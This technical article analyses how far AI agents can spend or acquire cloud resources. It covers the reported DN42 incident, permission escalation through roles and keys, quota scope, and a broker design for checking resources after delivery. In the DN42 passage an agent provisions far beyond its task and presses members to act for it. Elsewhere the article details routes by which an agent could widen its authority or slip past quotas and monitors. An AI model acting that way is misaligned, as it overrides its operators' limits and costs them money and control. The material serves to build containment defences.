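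To clean up after itself, an agent needs an accurate record of which resources exist, and early agents had trouble with this. Yang and colleagues tested four prototypes in 2025 on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Three used Azure Copilot, a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had adapted for Azure, and wrote Python code, command-line instructions or files for Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool. The fourth used GPT-4o to click through Azure's web portal.

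The creation tasks were to start one machine, start three on the same network, and connect three to a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic among them. The researchers ran each creation task eight times with different prompts. The update tasks were to attach a disk, switch on a diagnostic feature, and change a machine from the standard type to the discounted spot type. The agents also had to look up facts such as a machine's status or address.

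| Agent's interface | Creating | Updating | Looking up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Terraform | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web portal | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The Terraform agent succeeded at every creation task but only a third of the update tasks. Terraform's record of the resources it has created should have helped with updates, but it was too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the agent worked without part of it. The web agent, which could see the existing settings on the screen, succeeded twice as often at updates as at creation.

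These percentages are out of date, because current models can take in far more text and handle much longer tasks. The researchers also didn't count forgotten machines. But their result suggests that an agent may respond to a problem by creating duplicates if it can create resources reliably but can't see the ones it already has.

Newer agents still leave resources behind. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on infrastructure tasks and examines the state of the system after they finish. Across 18 configurations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last. They passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, and every configuration left something behind. An operator therefore can't assume *T* ends when the agent reports it is done.

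### The DN42 incident

The agent that ran up a $6,531 bill in May 2026 was trying to map DN42, a private hobby network whose members connect to each other over the internet and practise with the technologies that internet providers use. The main account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026).

On 9 May, JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry of members. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It asked an administrator to write the registration files, because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. The deadline was the following week, when the AWS key its user had given it would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission to write the files.

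The operator had restricted the agent's use of code repositories and set an expiry date on its key, but neither restriction limited spending. InfoQ reports that the agent had full access to AWS, and machines it started before the key expired would have kept running afterwards.

The user gave permission, and later that day the agent submitted its registration with a plan. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) describes the plan, which was to scan a whole block of 2¹²⁰ addresses (about 10³⁶) every hour at a combined 100 Gbps. One member estimated that scanning even a single subnet of 2⁶⁴ addresses at this speed would take on the order of a thousand years. Many other members had small rented servers with 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps connections, which that much traffic would have overwhelmed.

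For this task, the agent started five `m8g.12xlarge` machines with 240 processors and 960 GiB of memory in total. It also created load balancers and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request). According to community estimates cited by InfoQ, a rented $5-a-month server could have done the job.

The agent defined these resources in a template for CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service. A stack is the set of resources that CloudFormation creates from a template. InfoQ reports that the agent applied the template repeatedly, which duplicated the stack. Each new copy had its own machines, load balancers and functions.

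Meanwhile, the agent was waiting for the members to accept its registration. It reminded them several times that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". The members had concluded that it meant harm, so they tried to waste as much of its money as they could. They had it calculate how long its scan would take, gave it an elaborate opt-out procedure to run, and sent it to a web page full of random words.

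The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours because of the charges on their credit card. A request for donations was then emailed to DN42's mailing list, giving the AWS bill as $6,531.30, but the members refused. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, reviewed the evidence for this story. All of it comes from Lan Tian's article and the operator's statements, and the original posts aren't public. The size and cause of the bill are therefore the operator's word, although the account of what the agent wrote to the members is more detailed. The article also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. Nobody has established whether the operator had set up a budget alert.

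### What the $6,531 paid for

Five machines running for a day can't explain the bill. Vantage's price of $2.76768 an hour is for the `m8gd.12xlarge`, which has the same number of processors and the same amount of memory as the agent's machines but adds local disks, and normally costs more. At that price,

5 × 24 × $2.76768 = $332.12,

or about 5% of the total. Prices differ between regions, and the region isn't known, though members guessed Singapore. Even at twice the price, the five machines would account for only a tenth of the bill.

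The operator blamed the duplicated stacks for the bill, and Kelly repeats this explanation. If the whole bill was for machines, the agent would have needed about 98 of them running for the full 24 hours, or roughly 20 copies of the stack. If the agent added copies steadily during the day, it would have had about twice as many by the end. One member complained of "30 aws servers", which may have been a guess. Thirty machines running all day would have cost about $1,993, less than a third of the bill.

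Data transfer could account for the remaining $6,199. At apenwarr's 2013 average price, that sum would pay for about 90,000 GB of outbound traffic, which five machines at full speed could send in less than two hours. Lan Tian's article has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data leaving AWS's network), so the members evidently had this charge in mind. But the agent's machines spent much of the day waiting for a connection to DN42, and neither InfoQ nor Kelly gives an itemised bill. The duplicated stacks remain the best-supported explanation, though it is unknown how the cost was split between machines, load balancers, functions and traffic.

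Suppose the account had the quotas from the earlier example and the operator had calculated a boundary beforehand, but only in processors. The first stack would have used 240 of the 256 processors allowed in its region, leaving too few for the machines in a second copy. The operator would have expected to lose at most about $354 a day in that region, or $1,063 with all three regions full. The real bill was six times the larger figure. Either the account's quotas were much higher than in the example, or most of the money went on items that processor quotas don't cover.

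A useful bound for this agent would have needed separate terms for load balancers, function calls and outbound data. After the incident, the operator wrote that a new, smaller agent would get a restricted AWS key and scan at no more than 100 Mbps. At that rate it would send 1,080 GB a day, which would cost about $75 at the 2013 price. That figure can go into the formula if something outside the agent enforces the rate. If the rate is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, the traffic term still depends on the speed of the machines the agent can start.

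## Created resources that carry new permissions

A machine that an agent starts may have an identity with permissions the agent lacks. Derived authority means the permissions an agent gains through a resource it creates. It can raise the effective resource boundary during a task, even if nobody changes the agent's own policy.

The earlier agent's boundary was 768 processors across three regions. If that agent can start a machine whose role can start more machines in twenty regions, each with the same quota of 256 processors, its boundary rises to 5,120 processors. This is because the agent writes the machine's startup script, which can use the role's credentials.

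### What a call can return

A call can also return a key. On Google Cloud, software usually acts through a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that a caller with the right permission can create a private key for such an account, and that anyone who obtains the key can reach everything the account can. An agent with this permission can create a key before its own credential expires, and the key will work until someone revokes it.

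Other calls create a whole account. When a company creates an account through AWS Organizations, the service that manages its accounts, AWS automatically adds a role that gives users and roles in the company's management account full administrative control over the new account. Google Cloud's *Access control for projects with IAM* describes a similar rule that makes whoever creates a project its owner. Many AWS quotas apply per account, so a new account also brings new quotas. The company can prepare for this by attaching policies to the top level of its organization, because they apply to new accounts immediately.

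A call can also create another agent, and the first agent's boundary then includes whatever it can get the second one to do.

### Permission to attach an identity

AWS and Google Cloud both require one permission to create a machine and another to give it an identity. On AWS, the second is `iam:PassRole`. AWS explains why it is needed with the example of a user, Alice, who has no access to the storage service S3. If she could pass any role to a service, she could choose one with access to S3, and the service would work with the files on her behalf.

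When a request to start a machine includes a role, AWS checks whether the caller may start machines and pass that particular role. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* adds that the role must trust the service that will use it and belong to the same account as the caller.

AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* includes a sample policy that lets a caller start machines and pass them any role whose name begins with `DevTeam`. Suppose an agent has this policy in an account with three roles. `DevTeam-tests` can read one storage bucket, `DevTeam-deploy` can start machines in twenty regions, and `Admin` can do anything.

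| Agent's request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Start a machine with `Admin` | AWS refuses |
| Start a machine with no role, then attach `Admin` | AWS refuses the second call |
| Start 100 machines with `DevTeam-tests` | Succeeds if the quota has room |
| Start a machine with `DevTeam-deploy` | Succeeds, and the boundary now covers twenty regions |

The check stops the agent from using `Admin`, but it doesn't limit the number of machines or compare a role's permissions with the agent's. Whoever wrote the policy may not have known that `DevTeam-deploy` existed, or a colleague may have created it later. Listing the exact roles in the policy avoids this problem. If the agent can also create roles, AWS suggests requiring a permissions boundary on each one, which sets the maximum permissions the role can have.

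Even if the list of roles is exact, their permissions can change. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, a change to a role applies to every machine that uses it. If someone adds permissions to `DevTeam-tests` next month, the agent's 100 machines get them too. Investigators may also have trouble tracing what happened, because AWS doesn't log the passing of a role separately. They have to look for the role in the log entry for the call that created or changed the machine.

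AWS applies some roles without this check. An agent that creates a scaling group doesn't need `iam:PassRole` if it leaves the role unspecified, since AWS then uses a default role to manage the group. Systems Manager, AWS's tool for administering machines, can also pass its own role to new machines if the operator has turned on that option. An operator who doesn't let an agent pass roles should still review these defaults.

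The equivalent permission on Google Cloud is `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`. An agent that has this permission only for a `tests` account can't attach a `deploy` account to a machine, though it can attach `tests` to as many machines as the quota allows. Google Cloud offers a role that lets its holder attach an account but not create a token for it directly. This does little to limit an agent that can run code on the machine, because the code can get the account's credentials there.

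Google Cloud's default service accounts need particular care because they automatically receive the Editor role, which lets them create and change most resources in a project and create service-account keys. An agent with `actAs` permission for the whole project could attach a default account to a machine and create a key from there. The key would still work after the agent deleted the machine.

Google Cloud lists six services that used to let users attach certain service accounts without this check. In Cloud Composer, which runs scheduled workflows, for example, a user could attach any service account in the project. Google Cloud now requires the check, but some organizations whose users relied on the old behaviour keep that behaviour until an administrator turns it off.

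Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, largely combines the two permissions. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create workloads in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, implicitly gives access to many other resources there, such as stored secrets. A workload can also run as any service account in the namespace.

### Checking the resource after delivery

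The AWS and Google Cloud checks decide on a request before the resource exists. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a further decision after the provider delivers the resource and before the agent can use it. In their design, the agent sends requests to a broker that holds the real credentials. A signed grant sets out what the agent may acquire for a task and what it may hold at once. Each request goes through six steps:

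1. Propose: the agent asks for a resource, and the broker checks the request against the grant and records what it expects to receive.
2. Reserve: the broker sets aside anything the purchase will use up, such as money.
3. Dispatch: the broker saves the request under a fixed identifier and sends it to the provider. A retry uses the same identifier, so it doesn't count as a new purchase.
4. Quarantine: the result goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
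5. Resolve: the broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, including its role, its network access and whether it can create other resources.
6. Activate: the broker works out everything the agent would hold if it received this resource. If the grant allows that combination, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

The agent needs a new single-use permit each time it does something with the handle that the grant controls. Just before the action, the broker rechecks that the resource and the rules are unchanged. If the machine's role has changed since activation, the broker refuses the action, and the resource has to go through the last two steps again.

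The broker can easily quarantine a key by keeping it. For a cloud machine, Zhu and Wang suggest creating it disabled or unreachable, or putting access to it behind a gateway. On AWS, hiding the machine's address from the agent would not be enough, because the startup script could use the role's credentials before the broker had checked anything. AWS does allow the broker to start the machine without a role and attach one at activation. A running machine would still cost money and use up quota while quarantined.

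### What the transaction record leaves out

Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor that sees only the transaction record can't always make the right decision. The record contains the caller, the service it called, the price, the permitted scope, the signed order, the description of the item and the receipt. Suppose two orders have identical records, but one returns a machine that can read a single bucket and the other returns a machine with an administrator role. Any rule based only on the record gives the same decision for both orders, so the monitor either lets the administrator role through or blocks the harmless machine.

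The proof is correct, but its importance depends on what *z* contains. An AWS request specifies the role, so a monitor that reads the request and looks up the role's policy could often distinguish the two machines before either exists. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't apply if the provider guarantees an upper limit on what it will deliver. The proof matters most when the provider adds something that wasn't in the request, such as the role that Systems Manager can pass to a new machine.

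### Three purchases that pass a budget check

In Zhu and Wang's first example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the provider returns an administrator credential that can also act on outside networks. The purchase passes a budget check because the agent spent exactly the allowed amount. The broker finds the administrator permissions at the resolve step, leaves the credential in the vault, and records the purchase as paid for and delivered but not active.

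In the second example, the grant allows one active worker, and the agent enrols four free workers under four names. A spending limit can't block them because they are free, and a limit of one worker per name can't block them because each has a different name. The broker instead traces all four names to the same controller. It activates the first worker and refuses the other three, because each would bring the count to two. If the broker can't tell who controls a name, it refuses the request.

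In the third example, the agent buys a credential and gets a refund, but the credential still works. Suppose the price is $20, the budget is $20 and the grant allows one active credential. After the refund, the agent has $20 again and can buy another. If it repeats this *n* times, its net spending is zero and it has *n* working credentials. The broker prevents this by keeping payment and permission in separate records. The refund restores the money, but the first credential still fills the one-credential limit until the provider confirms that it is gone or something permanently blocks its use. The agent's report that it deleted the credential doesn't count as evidence.

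### Why new grants share one total

An agent may receive several grants during a long task, perhaps one for each subtask. If workers were counted separately for each grant, the limits would add up, so ten grants that each allowed one worker would allow ten in total. Any software that could issue grants could then raise the total limit by issuing another.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep one total for all grants that have the same issuer, controller and policy version. Everything the agent has active must satisfy the rules of every current grant, so a new grant can add a restriction but can't raise the limit on workers. The broker disables everything active under an old policy version before a new version takes effect, so updating the policy doesn't reset the count while the old workers keep running.

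By this definition, grants from different issuers count toward separate totals. If two departments each run an issuer and each allow the same agent one worker, the agent can have two workers. A company that wants one limit per agent has to use one issuer for all of that agent's grants.

A shared total can also limit combinations of credentials. A company might let an agent hold a credential that reads customer data or one that publishes to the web, but not both. A list of permitted credentials would include both, since each is acceptable alone. The broker can refuse the second because it checks everything the agent already holds.

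### The evaluation

Zhu and Wang tested the design on traces, which are recorded sequences of events such as a purchase, a delivery and an attempt to use the result. The traces covered five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. They wrote four benign and eight unsafe traces for each kind, 60 traces and 810 events in total. The unsafe traces included stronger permissions than the agent had ordered, several names for one controller, repeated deliveries and changes between approval and use.

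The software accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A rejection counted only if it came at the expected stage and for the expected reason. A second program that shared no decision code with the first agreed on all 60 traces.

The researchers then altered records to test whether the second program would detect the changes. In 74 tests they changed one field of a permit or receipt, and in another 15 they made other changes, such as reordering events. After changing the permits and receipts, they recalculated the records' digital fingerprints so that the program could not detect those changes from a mismatched fingerprint alone. The program rejected all 89 altered traces.

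For comparison, six simpler monitors checked only information such as the price, the permitted scope or the fields of the request. Each accepted all 60 traces, including the 40 unsafe ones. The researchers had designed every trace to pass those monitors, so the result illustrates their proof but doesn't measure how often real payment or permission systems fail.

In another test, which used real containers, the researchers ran nine cases through each of the components that send tool calls in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The broker created a Docker container without starting it, inspected it, and started it only if every check passed.

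| Cases, across both clients | Containers created | Containers started |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 normal requests | 2 | 2 |
| 6 with an unknown tool, missing context or an altered request | 0 | 0 |
| 8 with no permit, an outdated permit, a changed action or an altered container | 8 | 0 |
| 2 that tried to reuse a start certificate | 2 | 2, with no second start |

None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start request, which shows that the broker can create a resource, inspect it and refuse to start it. However, no language model chose the calls, and the containers had no network access or usable credentials. The test also did not include a cloud machine with a role attached, which is the case that matters most for derived authority.

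The researchers also audited 32 pieces of public documentation and data formats. Seven came from each of four protocols, which cover agent payments, online commerce, communication between agents and tool calls. The other four came from RepliBench, a benchmark of whether agents can copy themselves to new machines. The researchers checked each piece for the 39 fields that their activation decision uses. The field was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks, and no piece had all 39.

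That result is weaker than it sounds. In a separate analysis of the payment protocol, the researchers classed 18 of the 39 fields as ones the broker works out itself, so no outside source was likely to supply them all. The audit also left out the AWS and Google Cloud interfaces that describe a machine and its role. It supports the narrower conclusion that an operator can't learn from a payment record or tool description what a new resource can do.

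Tests on cases that the developers wrote themselves can show that the software follows its specification in those cases, and can catch mistakes when the code changes, but they can't show how often an agent would find a way around the software. The 40 unsafe traces apply the same eight ideas to each of five kinds of resource, and they are not a random sample of attacks. Even if they were, blocking all of them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

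The time the checks take is unlikely to be an obstacle. A complete trace took a median of about 2 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Max, excluding storage, network and provider delays.

### Calls outside the broker and missing evidence

Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, which cover far more situations than the tests do. The proofs depend on eleven assumptions, two of which are especially hard to meet on a cloud provider. Every relevant call must go through the broker, and the provider's evidence must show everything a resource can do, or at least set a reliable upper limit on it.

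Their own setup meets the first assumption by excluding general shell commands, direct network access, direct access to the container engine and unregistered tool servers. But coding agents often depend on shell commands and network access. The earlier agent in AgentCore Runtime could fetch its role's credentials and sign its own request, bypassing the broker. To prevent this, an operator would have to keep those credentials from the agent and block other routes to the provider.

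The broker can control how the agent uses a new machine, but code running on that machine can use the attached role to call AWS directly. The broker's total would not include any machines started that way. The activation check can prevent this if the grant excludes every role that can create resources, create keys or pass other roles. If the task needs a machine with those permissions, the machine's own calls have to go through the broker too.

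The second assumption requires the broker to understand the provider's permission system in detail. On Google Cloud, the `signBlob` permission lets its holder sign data as a service account and also create access tokens for that account, which the name doesn't suggest. Permissions can also form chains, so one service account may be able to get a token for a third account through a second, without ever holding the second account's credential. A broker that read only the permissions on the attached account's own resources could miss both routes.

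If the broker detects that some information is missing, it keeps the resource in quarantine, so the agent may be unable to finish its task. A permission the broker doesn't check for is more dangerous, because the broker would treat its description as complete and activate the resource.

Evidence can also go out of date, so the broker checks again before each action it controls. It doesn't check calls that a machine makes directly to AWS. If an operator removes the role from the machine's instance profile, the container through which AWS supplies the role, the change can take up to an hour to work. AWS recommends replacing the whole profile instead.

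## Where quotas count and where credentials apply

The agent in the earlier example could use 768 processors because AWS counts processors separately in each region and the agent's credential worked in three regions. Quota scope is the unit over which a quota counts, here one account in one region. Credential scope is the set of actions, resources, accounts, regions and times for which a credential is valid. An operator can change either without affecting the other.

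### The two scopes on four platforms

AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* describes quotas on machines that customers rent by the second. The quotas limit how many virtual processors an account's running machines may have in each region. Each quota covers one or more families of machine types, such as the Standard families or a family with graphics processors.

Most Google Cloud quotas apply to a project, and all applications in the project share them. Others apply to a folder of projects or a whole organization. Microsoft sets and enforces Azure's quotas for each subscription, the unit in which customers hold and pay for resources. In Kubernetes, an administrator sets the quotas, and each one applies to a single namespace (Kubernetes, *Resource Quotas*).

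Permissions mostly attach to identities. AWS's *Processing the request context* also describes policies that restrict a single session, a resource or every identity in an account.

| Platform | Compute quotas count over | Permissions attach to | Can one credential have its own quota? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | An account in one region | Users, groups and roles | Not for machines |
| Google Cloud | A project, usually in one region | Users, groups and service accounts | Not for machines, but there is one for creating projects |
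| Azure | A subscription in one region | Users, groups and program identities | Not for machines |
| Kubernetes | A namespace | Users, groups and service accounts | Not with the built-in quotas |

Google Cloud limits how many projects each user or service account can create, but every new project has its own quotas. If an agent's service account can create ten projects that each allow 24 processors, and can arrange billing for them, the agent can use 240 processors in total.

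Some Kubernetes products count resources by user. OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift, has a quota that covers several projects (its name for namespaces). In its example, all the projects that one user has requested may together contain at most 10 pods (groups of containers that run together) and 20 secrets. The quota counts every pod in those projects, including any that a colleague created, but not pods that the user creates in a colleague's project.

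vCluster, which runs virtual Kubernetes clusters inside a real one, can limit how many of them each user has. Clusters that a team owns count only towards the team's quota, so a member who has reached a personal limit of five may still be able to create a sixth for the team.

A per-user quota limits an agent separately from its user only if the agent has its own identity. If the agent acts under the user's identity, usage by both counts toward the same quota.

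### Why a policy allows the sixth machine

Before AWS decides on a request, it gathers the facts its policies can refer to, including the caller, the action, the resources, data about those resources and details such as the time of day. AWS's list of these facts does not include the number of machines the caller has already started. A policy that allows a request for one small machine will therefore allow the same request again, however many machines the caller has already started.

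A quota does keep a running total, but it counts everyone's machines. If *U* is the number of processors the whole account is using and *r* is the number in the new request, AWS allows the request only if

*U* + *r* ≤ *Q*,

where *Q* is the quota. To limit one agent, AWS would need to keep a separate *U* for that agent and compare it with a separate *Q*.

A sample policy in AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* lets users start only `t2.micro` and `t2.small` machines, each of which has one virtual processor. AWS suggests this restriction as a way to control costs. Suppose an agent with this policy works in an account that has a quota of five virtual processors and no other machines. The policy blocks a request for a 48-processor machine. If the agent then requests six `t2.small` machines one at a time, the policy allows all six requests, but the quota blocks the sixth.

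The number of small machines the agent can start depends on facts that have nothing to do with its policy:

| Account's quota | Processors other teams are using | Small machines the agent can start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 |

A policy can still limit a total if it lists the exact resources the agent may use. Another of AWS's samples lets users start and stop two existing machines, so an agent with only that permission can have at most two running. One of the policies in *Processing the request context* lets a user create a storage bucket with one particular name. Bucket names are unique, so the agent can create at most one. This doesn't work for new machines, because AWS chooses a machine's identifier when it creates the machine, so the operator can't list it in advance.

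The subnet with 50 free addresses, from Li and colleagues' example, offers a less direct way to limit new machines. An AWS sample policy refuses to start machines outside one named subnet, so creating another subnet would not help the agent. If only this agent uses the subnet, and the policy also allows only one-processor machines, the supply of addresses limits the agent to 50 processors from this service, even though neither rule counts machines or processors.

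### Several quotas for one credential

When a credential works in several accounts and regions, the agent's limit is the sum of their quotas:

total = sum of *Q*(*a*, *g*) over every account *a* and region *g* where the credential works.

Suppose an agent can use one role in a development account and another in a testing account, and both roles work in four regions. If each account has a quota of five processors in each region, the agent can use 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 processors. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists separate quotas for Spot Instances. If those are also five each and the agent can fill them too, it can use 80 processors across 16 quotas.

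The operator can reduce this total by narrowing the credential. One of AWS's sample policies denies every EC2 action outside the Frankfurt region. If both roles had this policy, the total would fall from 80 to 20. But the policy covers only EC2, so if the roles also permit other services, such as Lambda, the agent could still use those in every region.

Quotas for different machine families can also add up. AWS lists ten processor quotas for On-Demand machines and no combined limit, so if each were 100, an agent with access to every family could use 1,000 processors in one region. Azure prevents this by also limiting the total across all families in a region. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* gives a sample report from one region in which 13 families each have a quota of 100 processors, but the regional quota is also 100. The subscription is using 29, so an agent could add at most 71, in any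 mix of families.

That total covers one region of one subscription. According to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, large customers can pool their quota and move it between subscriptions, but Azure still enforces the limits in each subscription separately. Google Cloud has some global quotas that count use across all regions, so a credential that works in twenty regions gets no more from them than one that works in a single region.

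A Kubernetes quota applies only in a namespace where an administrator has created one. An agent that can create namespaces and start containers in them may therefore be able to avoid the quota by using a new namespace, where the only limit may be the size of the cluster.

### One quota for the agent and production

An agent can also disrupt other work without exceeding any limit. Suppose an account has a quota of 32 processors, and the company's website normally uses 16 but needs 28 at its busiest. At its operator's request, an agent starts four test servers with four processors each, so the account is now using all 32. When traffic rises, AWS refuses the website's request for 12 more. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* warns that a group of machines can reach a quota this way as it grows to handle traffic.

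The agent can cause the same problem overnight. Stopped machines don't count towards AWS's On-Demand quotas, so if the company stops its website's machines in the evening, the agent can use the freed quota and leave the company unable to restart them in the morning. On Azure, machines that the customer has stopped and released still count, so the company would keep the quota it needs to restart them. The disadvantage is that machines the agent switches off but doesn't delete also continue to use up quota.

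AWS customers can reserve capacity for later, and unused reservations count towards the quota. An agent with permission to make reservations could therefore fill the quota without starting a machine.

Limits on the number of requests cause a similar problem. Google Cloud limits how many requests each project can send to its virtual machine service per minute, and once a project reaches the limit, none of its programs can send more until the minute is over. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore delay an operator who is trying to delete its machines, if the agent's requests and the operator's count towards the same limit.

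### Charges that no quota counts

AWS has about 3,000 named quotas in each region, but some of them limit something other than what the customer pays for. For example, AWS's storage service, S3, limits the number of buckets but not the total amount of data in them.

Suppose an agent saves 1,000 GB of test results a day in one bucket, at $0.02 per GB per month. After 30 days the bucket contains 30,000 GB, which costs $600 a month until someone deletes it. The agent has used only one bucket of its quota and has rented no processors. It can do this from its sandbox, since uploading 1,000 GB a day takes only about 93 Mbps.

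Lowering the processor quota would have no effect on this bill, and it would not have helped the agency that paid $14,000 for one day of model calls. According to InfoQ, the agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, so it may never have needed more than the smallest processor quota.

### Credentials that can raise a quota

Providers let programs request more quota and often decide on these requests automatically. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports auto-approval of quota adjustments* (2025) announced that AWS would automatically approve increases for one of its databases within minutes. Support staff had previously reviewed them. On Azure, a script can request an increase for free with the `az quota create` command.

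Google Cloud says it accepts up to 300 quota requests per project per day through its programming interface and that automated systems evaluate most of them. *Compute Engine quota and limits overview* says Google Cloud's basic roles include permissions for managing quotas. Default service accounts automatically receive one of these roles, Editor. An operator may therefore unintentionally give an agent the power to request more quota.

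Suppose a quota starts at 10 processors and the agent asks to double it each time it reaches the limit. After three approvals, the quota is 80. Google Cloud may refuse any of these requests, but the operator doesn't know in advance which one, because the company keeps its criteria for automated reviews secret.

On AWS, a quota can also rise without a request from the agent. In November 2025, AWS released a feature that adjusts quotas automatically according to use (AWS, 2025). Customers have to turn it on, and it then requests an increase when use passes 80% of a quota, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. It works only for some quotas, and AWS can turn down the request. If an account has a quota of 100 and each increase adds 25%, four approvals raise the quota to 244. An agent that keeps starting machines would trigger each request just by using its existing quota.

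EC2 also raises its On-Demand quotas automatically based on usage, so an operator who relies on a quota to contain an agent can't assume it will stay fixed. AWS tells customers not to count on these increases either, because an application that needs more capacity might not get it.

In Kubernetes, no provider reviews quota changes. An agent that can edit the quota in its own namespace can set it to any number, so the Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict who can change or delete quotas.

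### A database outside the namespace quota

A Kubernetes quota can also fail to count resources that a controller creates outside the cluster. A controller is a program that watches for descriptions of resources, called objects, and creates what they describe. AWS Controllers for Kubernetes' *Deploy PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB Instances Using the ACK RDS Controller* describes a controller that creates databases on RDS, AWS's database service. The controller has its own AWS permissions. A user requests a database by submitting a `DBInstance` object with the machine type, the amount of storage and the name of a stored password.

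Suppose an agent works in a namespace with a quota of four pods, two processors and 2 GiB of memory. It has permission to create objects there but has no AWS credential. It stores a password and submits a `DBInstance` object. The controller requests the database from AWS, which checks the controller's permissions and starts the database on AWS's machines. The namespace's quota can count the stored password, but the namespace's pod, processor and memory usage stays the same. The database counts towards the AWS account's quota instead.

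Kubernetes can count some resources outside the cluster. Its built-in quotas can limit the number of load balancers and the total storage that a namespace requests, both of which often come from a cloud provider. An administrator can also limit the number of objects of almost any kind. For example, the setting `count/dbinstances.rds.services.k8s.aws=1` would allow at most one database in the namespace.

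That setting doesn't limit the database's size. AWS's basic example specifies a `db.t4g.micro` machine with 20 GB of storage, but an object that specifies a much larger machine and thousands of gigabytes also counts as one object. An agent that can edit the object could create a small database and enlarge it later without changing the count.

Capsule's *Custom Quotas* describes an add-on that can total any numeric field in a set of objects. It could add up the storage field of every `DBInstance` object and refuse a request that would take the total over 100 GB. It can't total the processors, because the object gives a machine type name, such as `db.m5.large`, instead of a number of processors. The administrator would have to limit the number of databases of each type instead.

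Capsule can also count resources across several namespaces. One of its examples limits a customer to five storage buckets in total, created through Crossplane, another tool that manages cloud resources from Kubernetes. However, Capsule's component for checking requests checks nothing by default, and Capsule only reports usage until an administrator turns that component on.

### When default quotas help

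If providers already set quotas low enough, an operator might not need to do anything more. AWS has given customers some reason to think so, since its *Service Limits* (2020) lists protection from accidental overuse and from "malicious actions intended to increase your bill" among the purposes of its limits. Microsoft likewise says quotas help protect customers from using resources by mistake.

Providers also use quotas to protect themselves. Google Cloud says its quotas are meant to keep usage fair among customers and reduce sudden spikes in demand. When a customer requests a higher quota, Google Cloud considers available capacity and how long the customer has used the service, and it sometimes asks for payment in advance. These criteria help it avoid shortages and unpaid bills, but they don't measure how many processors a particular agent needs.

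How much a default quota protects the customer depends on its size. The table uses the earlier example's price of $0.045 per processor-hour.

| Default quota | Processors per region | Most per region per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, Standard machines | 5 | $5.40 |
| Azure, pay-as-you-go | 20 | $21.60 |
| Azure, Enterprise Agreement | 350 | $378.00 |
| AWS, Standard machines, original default | 1,152 | $1,244.16 |

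*EC2's new vCPU-based on-demand limits*, by Rafferty, is the source of the original AWS figure and was written when AWS began to count processors instead of machines. The current AWS default closely fits an agent that needs two test servers with two processors each. The default for Azure's enterprise customers is more than 87 times what that agent needs.

AWS's default quotas for GPU instance families start at zero, so an agent in a new account can't rent these expensive machines On-Demand until AWS raises the quota.

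But companies often give agents access to accounts that already run other workloads, and those accounts need quotas above the default. *Required AWS service quotas*, part of the OpenShift documentation, lists a minimum quota of 100 processors for one cluster, which is 20 times the AWS default. Once the company has that quota, an agent in the same account and region can use whatever the cluster doesn't. In an example from AWS, a customer needs a quota of 192 processors for two machines with graphics processors, and could use the same quota for one machine of a newer type. An agent in that account could also use the quota to start the newer machine, regardless of its price.

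The default quota would have stopped the agent that tried to scan DN42. Each of its five machines had 48 processors, so AWS would have refused to start even one. If all five ran in one region, the account's quota there was at least 240 processors. Nobody has reported why it was so high. The operator may have requested an increase for earlier work, or AWS may have raised the quota as the account's use grew.

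## Spending limits and how late they act

Processors, storage, network traffic and model calls all cost money, so one limit in dollars could in principle cover everything an agent might buy, including items that no quota counts. The problem is timing. A provider checks a quota before it starts a machine, but it usually works out the cost after the customer has used the machine. If an agent can spend at most *R* dollars an hour, and the provider stops all charges *D* hours after they reach a cap of *C* dollars, then

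final bill ≤ *C* + *R* × *D*.

With a delay of 24 hours, the earlier agent, whose 768 processors cost $34.56 an hour, could exceed any cap by $829.44. To keep the bill below $1,000, an operator would have to set the cap at about $170. An agent that spends $50,000 an hour reaches $1,000 in 72 seconds, so no cap can keep its bill below that amount unless the provider reacts in less time.

### From use to action on AWS

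When an agent uses an AWS resource, AWS first records the cost. The AWS Budgets tool then compares the total with the operator's limit, and AWS sends an alert or takes an action that the operator chose in advance.

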